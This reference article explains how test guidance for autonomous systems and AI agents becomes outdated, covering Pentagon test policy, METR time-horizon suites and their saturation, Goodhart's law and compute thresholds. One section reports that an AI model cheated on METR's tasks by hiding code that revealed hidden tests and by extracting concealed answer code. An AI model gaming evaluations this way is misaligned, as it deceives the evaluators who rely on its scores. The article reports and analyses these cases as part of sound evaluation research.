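# Keeping test guidance valid when autonomous systems gain capabilities it did not foresee

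## What is test guidance, and how can a new capability overtake it?

Test guidance is any text that specifies how to test a system or what results to require of it. It includes both orders that military programmes must obey and exam questions that a university group puts online hoping others will use them. These texts direct test and evaluation, which means collecting evidence about how a system behaves and using it to judge whether the system is safe and fit for use.

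People who write test guidance make assumptions about what a system will be able to do, how it might fail and what a tester could measure. An autonomous capability is a system's ability to carry out a task without continuous human control. An uncrewed boat that picks its own route has one, as does an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. Autonomous systems keep gaining abilities that the writers did not foresee, but the guidance usually stays in force. Testers can then follow it exactly and produce results that no longer mean what the writers intended.

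The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), referred to here as the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook, is one official treatment of this problem. It is mainly for government teams that do developmental testing, which looks for faults and missed specifications while engineers are still building a system. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its intended users under realistic conditions. The guidebook explains the policies that apply to autonomous military systems, describes the difficulties of testing them and recommends methods. It covers systems that act physically on the ground, in water, in the air or in space, whether they run on machine learning or complex hand-written rules. It excludes commercial systems with no military use, as well as business software and decision aids that do not act physically, so it does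 not cover an AI agent that works only through software.

### Autonomy and AI

The guidebook distinguishes autonomy from AI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that somebody has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way to do the task. The department gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle. A machine-learning component interprets the camera images, the route planner may run on hand-written rules, and another component combines the two to brake and steer. Engineers could build the whole vehicle without machine learning, and it would still be autonomous.

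The distinction changes what testers measure. They can test the vision component on its own, for instance by counting how often it recognises a pedestrian. The department calls such figures measures of performance. To judge whether the complete vehicle delivers its cargo safely on a mission, testers need measures of effectiveness.

How guidance defines its subject also affects how long it remains applicable, though the guidebook does not draw this conclusion. If guidance defines its subject by technique, it can stop applying when a new software version uses a different technique for the same task. Guidance that defines its subject by the delegated task would still apply.

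### Who issues guidance, and whom it binds

The Pentagon ranks its own binding documents. The Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026) sets out who may sign each kind and how each may be changed ("Department of War" has been the Department of Defense's secondary name since autumn 2025). Directives rank highest, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve a directive, except for some that charter particular offices. A directive binds every part of the department. Under the 2026 rules, it sets policy and assigns responsibilities in no more than twelve pages and leaves procedures to lower-ranking documents.

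Instructions come next, and manuals give the detailed procedures for carrying them out. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets policy for operational testing and for live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and destroys targets. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies that policy to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The director of operational test and evaluation approved both. They bind the department's own organisations. The companies that build the systems meet the requirements through their contracts, because the department has to put any direction to the public into the Code of Federal Regulations. The director can approve deviations from the manual for programmes the office oversees, which allows some flexibility without rewriting the manual.

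Changing any of these texts takes months. The responsible office must review each one every year and should update or cancel it within ten years. A substantive change, which is limited to less than a quarter of the text, goes through 98 working days of review, coordination and approval, or 120 if the office requests an extra legal review. A full reissue takes 160 working days, or 192 with the legal review, which is roughly eight or nine months. None of these figures includes drafting time. For urgent matters, the office can use a temporary memorandum, which takes 91 working days and lapses after two years unless extended. Senior officials can also agree to a faster schedule for a priority. The ten-year limit is not firm, because only the temporary memorandum expires, and the Department of War instruction gives two different ages at which administrators are to consider removing an old text,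 ten years in a table and twenty in a later paragraph.

Guidebooks are not among the five kinds of issuance recognised in the instruction. Instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook, which comes from the department's office for developmental testing, is described in its scope section as "not a directive", so testers can ignore it without breaking a rule. The office can also replace a chapter when it stops being useful, because guidebooks are not subject to the slower timetable for revising binding texts.

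In section 1.2 of the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook, the office describes the text as a snapshot of the best information available at the time of writing. It warns that some of the challenges, methods and tools in the guidebook may become outdated, and that important new ones may appear which the text does not mention. The office intends to update and expand the guidebook "on a relatively frequent basis", but section 1.2 sets no interval for updates and names no event that would force one, so a reader cannot tell from it when a revision is overdue.

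A policy change had already made part of the guidebook out of date when it appeared. Its policy chapter describes Instruction 5000.89 as the source of the department's requirements for developmental, operational and live-fire testing. But the Department of the Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) had recorded, seven months before the guidebook appeared, that Instruction 5000.98 had replaced all policy on operational and live-fire testing. If the writers can miss a policy change within their own department, they may also miss a change in what systems can do.

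Technical standards written outside government serve much the same purpose as government guidance. One example is IEEE 1872.1-2024, a standard for describing robot tasks, which the guidebook lists in its references. It comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation cites it. A working group drafts revisions, and the association's balloters vote on them. A standard becomes inactive if nobody revises it within ten years.

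The loosest kind of guidance is the recommended benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers publish for others to use. In 2018, researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released a well-known example, GLUE, which consists of nine tests of how well software understands English. Nobody was required to use it, but it had influence because people who built language models wanted to report a score that others would recognise. Its makers can issue a new version whenever they like, but they cannot make anybody switch to it, and old scores stay in circulation.

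### Four ways of being overtaken

Sections 3.6 and 3.7 of the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook list gaps, undermined intent, perverse incentives and outdated metrics as problems that can arise when technology advances. This reference uses its own grouping. A new capability can overtake test guidance because no clause covers it, because the measure saturates, because an assumption behind a clause becomes false, or because a clause now rewards the wrong behaviour. This reference separates these causes because they show up differently in test results, and two of them may not show up at all.

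The simplest way for a new capability to overtake test guidance is for the guidance to have no clause covering it. The Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems has such a gap. Its procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that carry the right answer. As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) or other advanced types. The department promises to update it when test procedures for those types mature. If a programme retrains its vehicle by reinforcement learning, the manual no longer applies, even though the delegated task is the same. Instruction 5000.98 still calls for operational testing, so the programme must test the vehicle without the manual's procedures.

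Guidance for developmental testing has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), a companion volume, leaves the testing of generative AI and a fuller account of reinforcement learning to future releases, and Jordan and Sparrow listed both among the planned contents of a second edition. The guidebook at least states these gaps. When the writers have not noticed a gap, a tester is likely to apply the closest clause to a case it was not written for, and the report will look complete.

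A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer separates them or shows their limits. The guidance still covers these systems, but the results are no longer informative. GLUE reached this point in about a year. By 2019 the best systems had passed the score of non-expert humans, and researchers published a harder successor, SuperGLUE. The GLUE tasks were as valid as before, but a rule that required, say, a human-level score would from then on have admitted one strong system after another, and testers would have learned very little about any of them. Saturation is comparatively easy to notice because the scores visibly cluster near the maximum.

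False assumptions are harder to catch, because the system may keep passing its tests. A conventional test plan samples some conditions, and evaluators infer what happens in between. That inference is sound only if similar conditions produce similar behaviour. Machine-learning models can react sharply to small changes in input, and the February 2025 Department of Defense guidebook lists this sensitivity among the factors that undermine generalising from particular tests. If a plan samples only noon and dusk, a vehicle that stops for a barrier at both times passes, but evaluators may still not know how it behaves in the low sun of late afternoon.

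Another assumption is that a rebuilt system will match the one that was tested. Engineers expect conventional software rebuilt from the same source code with the same tools to be the same program, so a clause can reasonably let the test results carry over. But the Department of Defense manual warns that repeated training runs on identical inputs can yield different models. Results from one model therefore do not automatically hold for its replacement, even when the training data and specification are unchanged. Section 3.7 of the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook describes a related case, acquisition rules based on the assumption that a system stays static once it is in service.

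In the remaining case the clause does harm, because meeting it leads developers away from its purpose. This could happen with the test dataset that the manual has developers and testers share so that both evaluate the model in the same way. Sharing test cases was a modest risk with hand-coded software, because a programmer had to write the cheat deliberately. But a model that learns from data can learn the answers if test items get into its training data, and developers who check every version against the shared set will tend to keep whichever version happens to suit it. Either way, the score rises even if performance in the field does not improve. The manual therefore also calls for an independent dataset that shares no items with the others and that testers do not share with developers. A clause that set a pass mark on the shared set alone would reward developers for tuning the model to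 that set.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, cautioned that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance, and it favoured revising the metrics repeatedly as development proceeds. Even a developer who works honestly to improve a poorly correlated measure will misdirect effort. Section 3.6 of the guidebook mentions numeric limits on computing power. A developer can deliberately design a system to stay just below such a limit and so avoid the scrutiny it was meant to trigger.

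## How quickly do tests of autonomous capability go out of date?

Saturation is the easiest of these failures to put a date on. Testers can estimate in advance how long a test of AI agents will stay informative by using the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

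METR's figures mostly concern software agents, not vehicles or boats. But its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving, using less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth in those fields, though the time horizons differed widely.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has success criteria that a program can check. In the original collection, the shortest task took a person one second and the longest took 16 hours.

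METR next times people on the tasks. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody needed while checking the task for faults. The people it times start each task without knowing the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

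To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff adjust this set-up on a small group of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger group. Reviewers look at runs that may involve cheating and rescore them where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the model's probability of success is

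p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, H × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's odds of success also vary between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On METR's first suite, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

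### How the suite reached its limit

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its horizons on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, reached one hour. The later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes, the longest horizon in the table. These figures are approximate, partly because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March.

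In May, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same day, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this test suite.

The suite had too few tasks that such a model would fail. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs results from much longer tasks, but only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, METR can hardly distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60. The timings for long tasks are also rough, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

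METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described work on longer tasks, which METR needed because the best models could already complete many of the existing ones. METR released the enlarged suite on 29 January 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated", and the notice about unreliable measurements came 99 days after the release.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the next set of results on 20 November. By then METR had been building longer tasks for about a year, and for the last six months its published suite could not reliably measure the strongest models. Although METR specialises in this work, it took longer to build a replacement than the enlarged suite had lasted.

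### Estimating the life of a suite

A short calculation would have predicted much of this. Suppose that the horizon today is H and that it doubles every T months. After t months it will be H × 2^(t/T). The suite stops measuring the best models when their horizon reaches C, the longest task length that the suite can measure reliably. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the life of the suite:

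L = T × log₂(C/H)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between today's horizon and the limit. There are four doublings between one hour and 16 hours, so the suite lasts four doubling times. METR's estimates of the doubling time, T, vary with the period and the suite.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Life of a suite, from 1 hour to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, on the enlarged suite | about 12 months |
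| 4 months | the faster pace that METR thought possible from 2024 | 16 months |
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 28 months |

METR's exact figure for the trend since 2019 is 196 days, which would give nearer 26 months than 28.

Later results fit the shorter estimates. The time horizon grew from one hour to at least 16 hours in the roughly 13 months between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. That is four doublings, or one every three and a quarter months, and the true pace may have been faster because 16 hours is a lower bound. This is not a fully independent check on the 89-day figure, which METR had calculated partly from the same models, but the Mythos result came later and implied a pace close to that estimate.

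Lengthening the tasks so that C doubles adds only one doubling time to the life of the suite. If the horizon doubles every four months, making the suite last one more year requires tasks eight times as long, which is 128 hours instead of 16. Each person METR times would then need more than three working weeks to finish one task.

Models also improve while a test suite is being built. A team might start work when the best models have a five-hour horizon, spend a year building its suite and want to use it for another year. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold over those two years, and the suite's longest tasks would have to take a person 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

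### How far to trust the estimate

An error in H can change the answer considerably. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's H ran from 170 to 729 minutes, with a central estimate of 320. If the limit is 16 hours and the doubling time is four months, the central estimate gives the suite about six more months. The low end of the interval gives it ten months, and the high end less than two. A tester deciding when to start on a replacement would be wise to plan for the shortest of these times.

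Errors in the human timings may matter less than their effect on the horizons suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. A systematic error in the timings, as large as the spread between individuals, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task is mistimed by the same factor, C is wrong by that factor too, and the ratio C/H in the formula stays the same. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. However, the reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong.

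The choice of tasks has a larger effect on T. METR's trend since 2024 showed a doubling every 109 days on its old suite and every 89 days on the new one. From the old suite to the new one, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Its estimate of how fast AI progresses, and therefore of how long its suite will last, depends partly on which tasks it included.

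Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a more flexible curve than METR's. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely more difficult. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that starts with GPT-4 includes some of these easy doublings and may make T look too short for longer tasks. The 13-month rise from one hour to 16 hours is a better guide because it lies entirely above the easy range.

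The doubling time for time horizons may also be shrinking. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported on an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months, and a test suite expected to last 16 months would last a little over eight. But the scores cover only one company's models and use that company's own version of a general capability index, and nobody has shown that time horizons rose in step with them.

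A rougher estimate covers more kinds of test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Language models drafted most of that report under human direction, so the figure deserves only modest weight as evidence, but it is of the same order as the estimates for METR's suite.

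### Failing before the limit

The formula assumes that a suite works until the horizon reaches C, but it can fail sooner. This happened in June, when METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

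METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | none stated |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, changing the scoring rule makes as much difference as 18 months of progress. The usual rule gives a result below the 16-hour limit, so a tester who saw only that number might think the suite was still working. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

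The right way to score cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether a model can do the work within the rules. A tester worried about computer security might reasonably count extracting hidden code as evidence of ability. When cheating is rare, the choice hardly affects the result, and guidance can leave it unstated without much harm. But for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, a maximum time horizon has no definite meaning unless the guidance specifies how to score cheating.

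METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. When an independent test stops working, the evaluator may have to rely on the developer's own evidence in this way. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published account, though METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

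Faulty tasks can also spoil a test suite early. People can mistake this for saturation because scores stop rising in both cases. The remedy for saturation is harder tasks, since the existing ones may be sound but too easy. A faulty task can give the wrong result however capable the model is, so it needs to be repaired or removed. Replacing it with a harder task that nobody has checked may only introduce new faults.

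METR's January revision shows that even a carefully built suite can have many faulty tasks. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the suite in total. METR generally made these changes because tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. None of the changes were made because a task was too easy.

In February 2026 OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that models try to fix, after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so scores could level off somewhere in the eighties even if models were still improving. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. With errors in both directions,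 readers could not tell from a score alone whether it understated or overstated what a model could do.

In July 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, another version of the benchmark. Anyone who had required SWE-bench Verified in their tests and then switched to Pro on OpenAI's advice would have had to change the requirement twice in about five months.

### Do tests tied to real work last longer?

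The estimates so far that tests have short useful lives come from tasks that a program can score. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because developers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. If so, tests based on such work should stay useful for longer.

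Data from inside the companies also suggest that benchmark-based estimates overstate how well models handle real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR-style estimates, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their own staff gave to AI models. The models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam had raised OpenAI's published figure to about 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the models' tools.

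Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to it. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, a gap of three or four times would remain.

How long a test stays valid depends heavily on whether models are only worse at real work or also improve at it more slowly. If their horizon on real work is 33 times lower but grows just as quickly, the test lasts about five doublings longer, which is 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. After that one-off gain, the test goes out of date as fast as any other. If models also improve more slowly at real work, T is longer, so each remaining doubling takes more time.

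Naam argues that the rate is lower too. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company. Unlike a fixed suite, internal tasks may also get harder as models improve, because staff may give better models harder work, and the success rate could then stay flat while capability grew. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that OpenAI also finds weaker results on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what this means.

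METR's November update came somewhat closer to real work by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the same article reports that newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar is set lower than usefulness.

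Tasks like these may well stay informative for longer than the coding tasks did, but they measure progress more coarsely. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. Two verdicts a year apart can show that models improved, but they do not give a doubling time. A tester who relies on such tasks therefore has no value of T for the formula and cannot estimate when to start building a replacement.

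## What should guidance fix in writing, and what should it leave open?

If new systems will make a number outdated within a year or two, the simplest remedy is to keep numbers out of the guidance. The Department of Defense recommends something close to this in section 3.6 of its 2025 guidebook, where it says policy should specify outcomes, decisions and processes rather than metrics. An outcome is what a system has to achieve or avoid in use. A decision is a choice somebody must make, such as whether the system may enter service, and a process is the series of steps leading to it. A metric is a quantity with a required value, such as a 95% detection rate.

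The department gives two reasons. The first is that technology overtakes metrics, sometimes very rapidly. The short working lives of METR's test suites support this. The second is that a clear numerical target or limit gives people a reason to aim at it or stay just clear of it. Its example of better drafting is Directive 3000.09, which ties senior review to a decision (selecting and engaging a target) rather than a number.

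This advice is about policy, which has to cover many systems for many years. For a single system's requirements, the department wants nearly the opposite. Section 4.2.1 describes effective requirements as specific, verifiable and explicit, because testers need to build a test suite from them. The two passages are compatible if the numbers go into documents that apply to one system or that officials can change quickly. But the department gives no advice in section 3.6 on where to put the numbers, and deciding that is most of the problem.

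### How a target spoils a measure

The department's point about incentives rests on Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, he said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by somebody using it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who quote Goodhart's original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that this can happen in several distinct ways, some of which involve no dishonesty.

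Selection alone can do it, as when a developer keeps whichever version of a model happens to suit a shared test set. Each version's score is its true quality, V, plus an error, E, that depends on which images happened to be in the test. If V and E are independent and normally distributed, a version that scores m points above the average is on average better than the others by only

m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

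where var is the variance, a measure of spread. When the errors vary as much as the true quality does, half of the winner's lead is luck. The developer has not cheated, but the winning score overstates how good the model is, and trying more versions makes the overstatement larger.

A measure can also fail when someone pushes it outside the range in which it used to work. Among ordinary vision models, a higher pedestrian detection rate is associated with safer driving. If a contract pays only for detection, the developer can raise the rate by having the model report a pedestrian at the slightest doubt. The vehicle then brakes for shadows, and other cars can hit it from behind.

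Deliberate manipulation is the main concern of the paper that the department cites, *Goodhart's Law* (2022), by Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues at CNA, the research organisation also known as the Center for Naval Analyses. According to CNA's summary of the paper, direct measures of effectiveness are hard to manipulate, but they are also hard to obtain and sometimes impossible to define. Analysts therefore often settle for measures of performance that correlate with the effect they want. These are easier to collect but also easier to manipulate.

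CNA's defence examples include body counts in Vietnam and the "use-it-or-lose-it" rule in programme budgets. American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to follow, so they measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and officers had reason to report high numbers. The total may not have been much too high, because many deaths happened where nobody could count them, but a unit's own count was no longer good evidence of how well it had fought. Pentagon officials compare programme spending with benchmarks because slow spending can signal trouble. A manager who risks losing unspent money has a reason to spend it whether or not the programme benefits.

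CNA also lists fighter readiness rates. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a recent case. Since 2020 the Pentagon had paid its contractor hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives to improve the F-35's readiness. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that the aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share for all its missions fell from 38% to 25%. GAO found that the incentives had failed partly because the programme office paid fees for performance that did not match what the military services required. It does not accuse the contractor of manipulating the figures. The fault lay in the threshold for earning a fee.

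Not every failed target is an example of Goodhart's law. In 2018 the defence secretary, James Mattis, ordered the services to bring four types of fighter to 80% readiness. All four missed the target, according to *Air Force Moves the Goalposts*, by the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, a campaign group. The F-22, for example, reached 51% in the 2019 fiscal year. But the reported rates still showed how far short the aircraft were.

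Changing a definition can change a figure without anyone falsifying a result. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's New Fighter Math Doesn't Add Up for Critics* describes how the Air Force reached a total of 1,271 fighters by counting backup aircraft and reserves that replace losses along with the aircraft assigned to missions. The motive is not obvious, since a healthier-looking fleet could weaken the service's case for new aircraft. But anyone comparing the total with earlier ones would see growth that had not happened.

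The remedies that CNA recommends differ from the advice in section 3.6. They mostly keep numerical measures and try to improve and protect them: use measures of effectiveness where practicable, set definitions that are hard to manipulate, take data from outside the organisation being measured, vary the measures at random, and have a red team try to beat a measure. Some of these protections are awkward to put in guidance, because a contractor has to know the requirement before building anything. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing what they will measure but withholding the particular cases, as with the independent dataset in the department's manual for AI-enabled systems.

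### Compute thresholds

Section 3.6's only example of a metric is a numeric compute threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the government information, including the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

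Compute is an input, so these rules assume that models trained with more of it are more capable. However, Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. A threshold set between the two amounts would have applied only to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

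The explanation is how developers divide their compute between pre-training, which teaches a model from a very large body of data, and post-training, which then improves its behaviour and skills. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways of post-training "reasoning models" that gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

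The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, or by a factor of about nine. If compute falls in proportion to cost, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations now needs about 2.2 × 10^25. That puts it below the American threshold but still above the European one, although it is no less capable. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving as a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

Other models besides GPT-5 would also have fallen below the American threshold. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of those models would have used less than 6 × 10^25, putting them over the European threshold but under the American one.

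According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because it was under pressure from competitors and a larger model would have needed more time and experiments. The department's account of incentives does not explain this case, in which a threshold could lose its meaning without anyone trying to avoid it.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary and predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, a fixed threshold would become outdated. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate they go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 17 months, so a threshold that once covered only exceptional models comes to cover ordinary ones. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI also estimated that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available within a year in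 open models that run on a personal computer. Models of that size generally take far less compute to train, so a capability that first appears in a model covered by the rules may appear a year later in one that is not.

Training compute is also hard to define. Developers can use a large model to generate training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's compute should include what was used to train the large one. It is unclear, too, whether to count experiments, which use much of a company's compute but are not part of the final training run. If guidance sets a threshold without defining what counts towards it, developers have to decide.

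There is nevertheless a good case for thresholds of this kind, because a developer can easily check them before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished or half-finished model. For the usual design of language model, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the AI Act's threshold. The Act takes advantage of this early check by requiring developers to give notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

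The European threshold is also only a first filter. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing those risks. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

This defence works better for false alarms than for misses. A developer whose model crosses the threshold without being dangerous has to make an argument to the Commission, which is a modest burden. A dangerous model below the threshold triggers no notice, so officials have to learn of it some other way. A first filter should therefore be set low enough to miss very few dangerous models. Judging by GPT-5 and its contemporaries, a threshold of 10^25 did this much better than one of 10^26. The criticism in section 3.6 is fair if a compute figure replaces a test result, but too harsh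 if the figure only decides whom to test.

### The trouble with outcomes

Outcome language lasts longer, but it can leave a tester with nothing to test. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for insurers, who want to know whether a customer's AI agent meets a standard. Because the technology changes every few months, the writers of a standard must either set specific requirements and revise them just as often, or use abstract phrases such as "state-of-the-art" or "best practices". Abstract wording gives little guidance to the people who must comply or the auditors who check them.

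The phrase "state of the art" refers to whatever the leading developers are doing, so if the whole industry tests badly, a poor test meets the requirement. Its meaning also changes without notice, so a contractor who designs a test in January cannot know what standard the auditor will apply in October.

Trout and colleagues compare how four AI standards treat hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) to show the range of possible wording.

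| Standard and issuer | What it requires on hallucinations | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Specific safeguards, such as citations that users can see, and a pass in outside evaluations | Quarterly |
| AI Risk Management Framework, US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Nothing binding, but it names the risk and recommends safeguards | Every several years |
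| STAR for AI, Cloud Security Alliance | A general check for invalid outputs, with no prescribed method | Unknown |
| ISO 42001, International Organization for Standardization | Documented verification and validation, with no mention of hallucinations | Probably every five years |

Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for the company behind AIUC-1. They disclose this and also acknowledge that the standard is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". The comparison still shows why an abstract text can last. ISO 42001 does not need frequent revision on hallucinations because it contains nothing specific about them that could go out of date. How long guidance lasts is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

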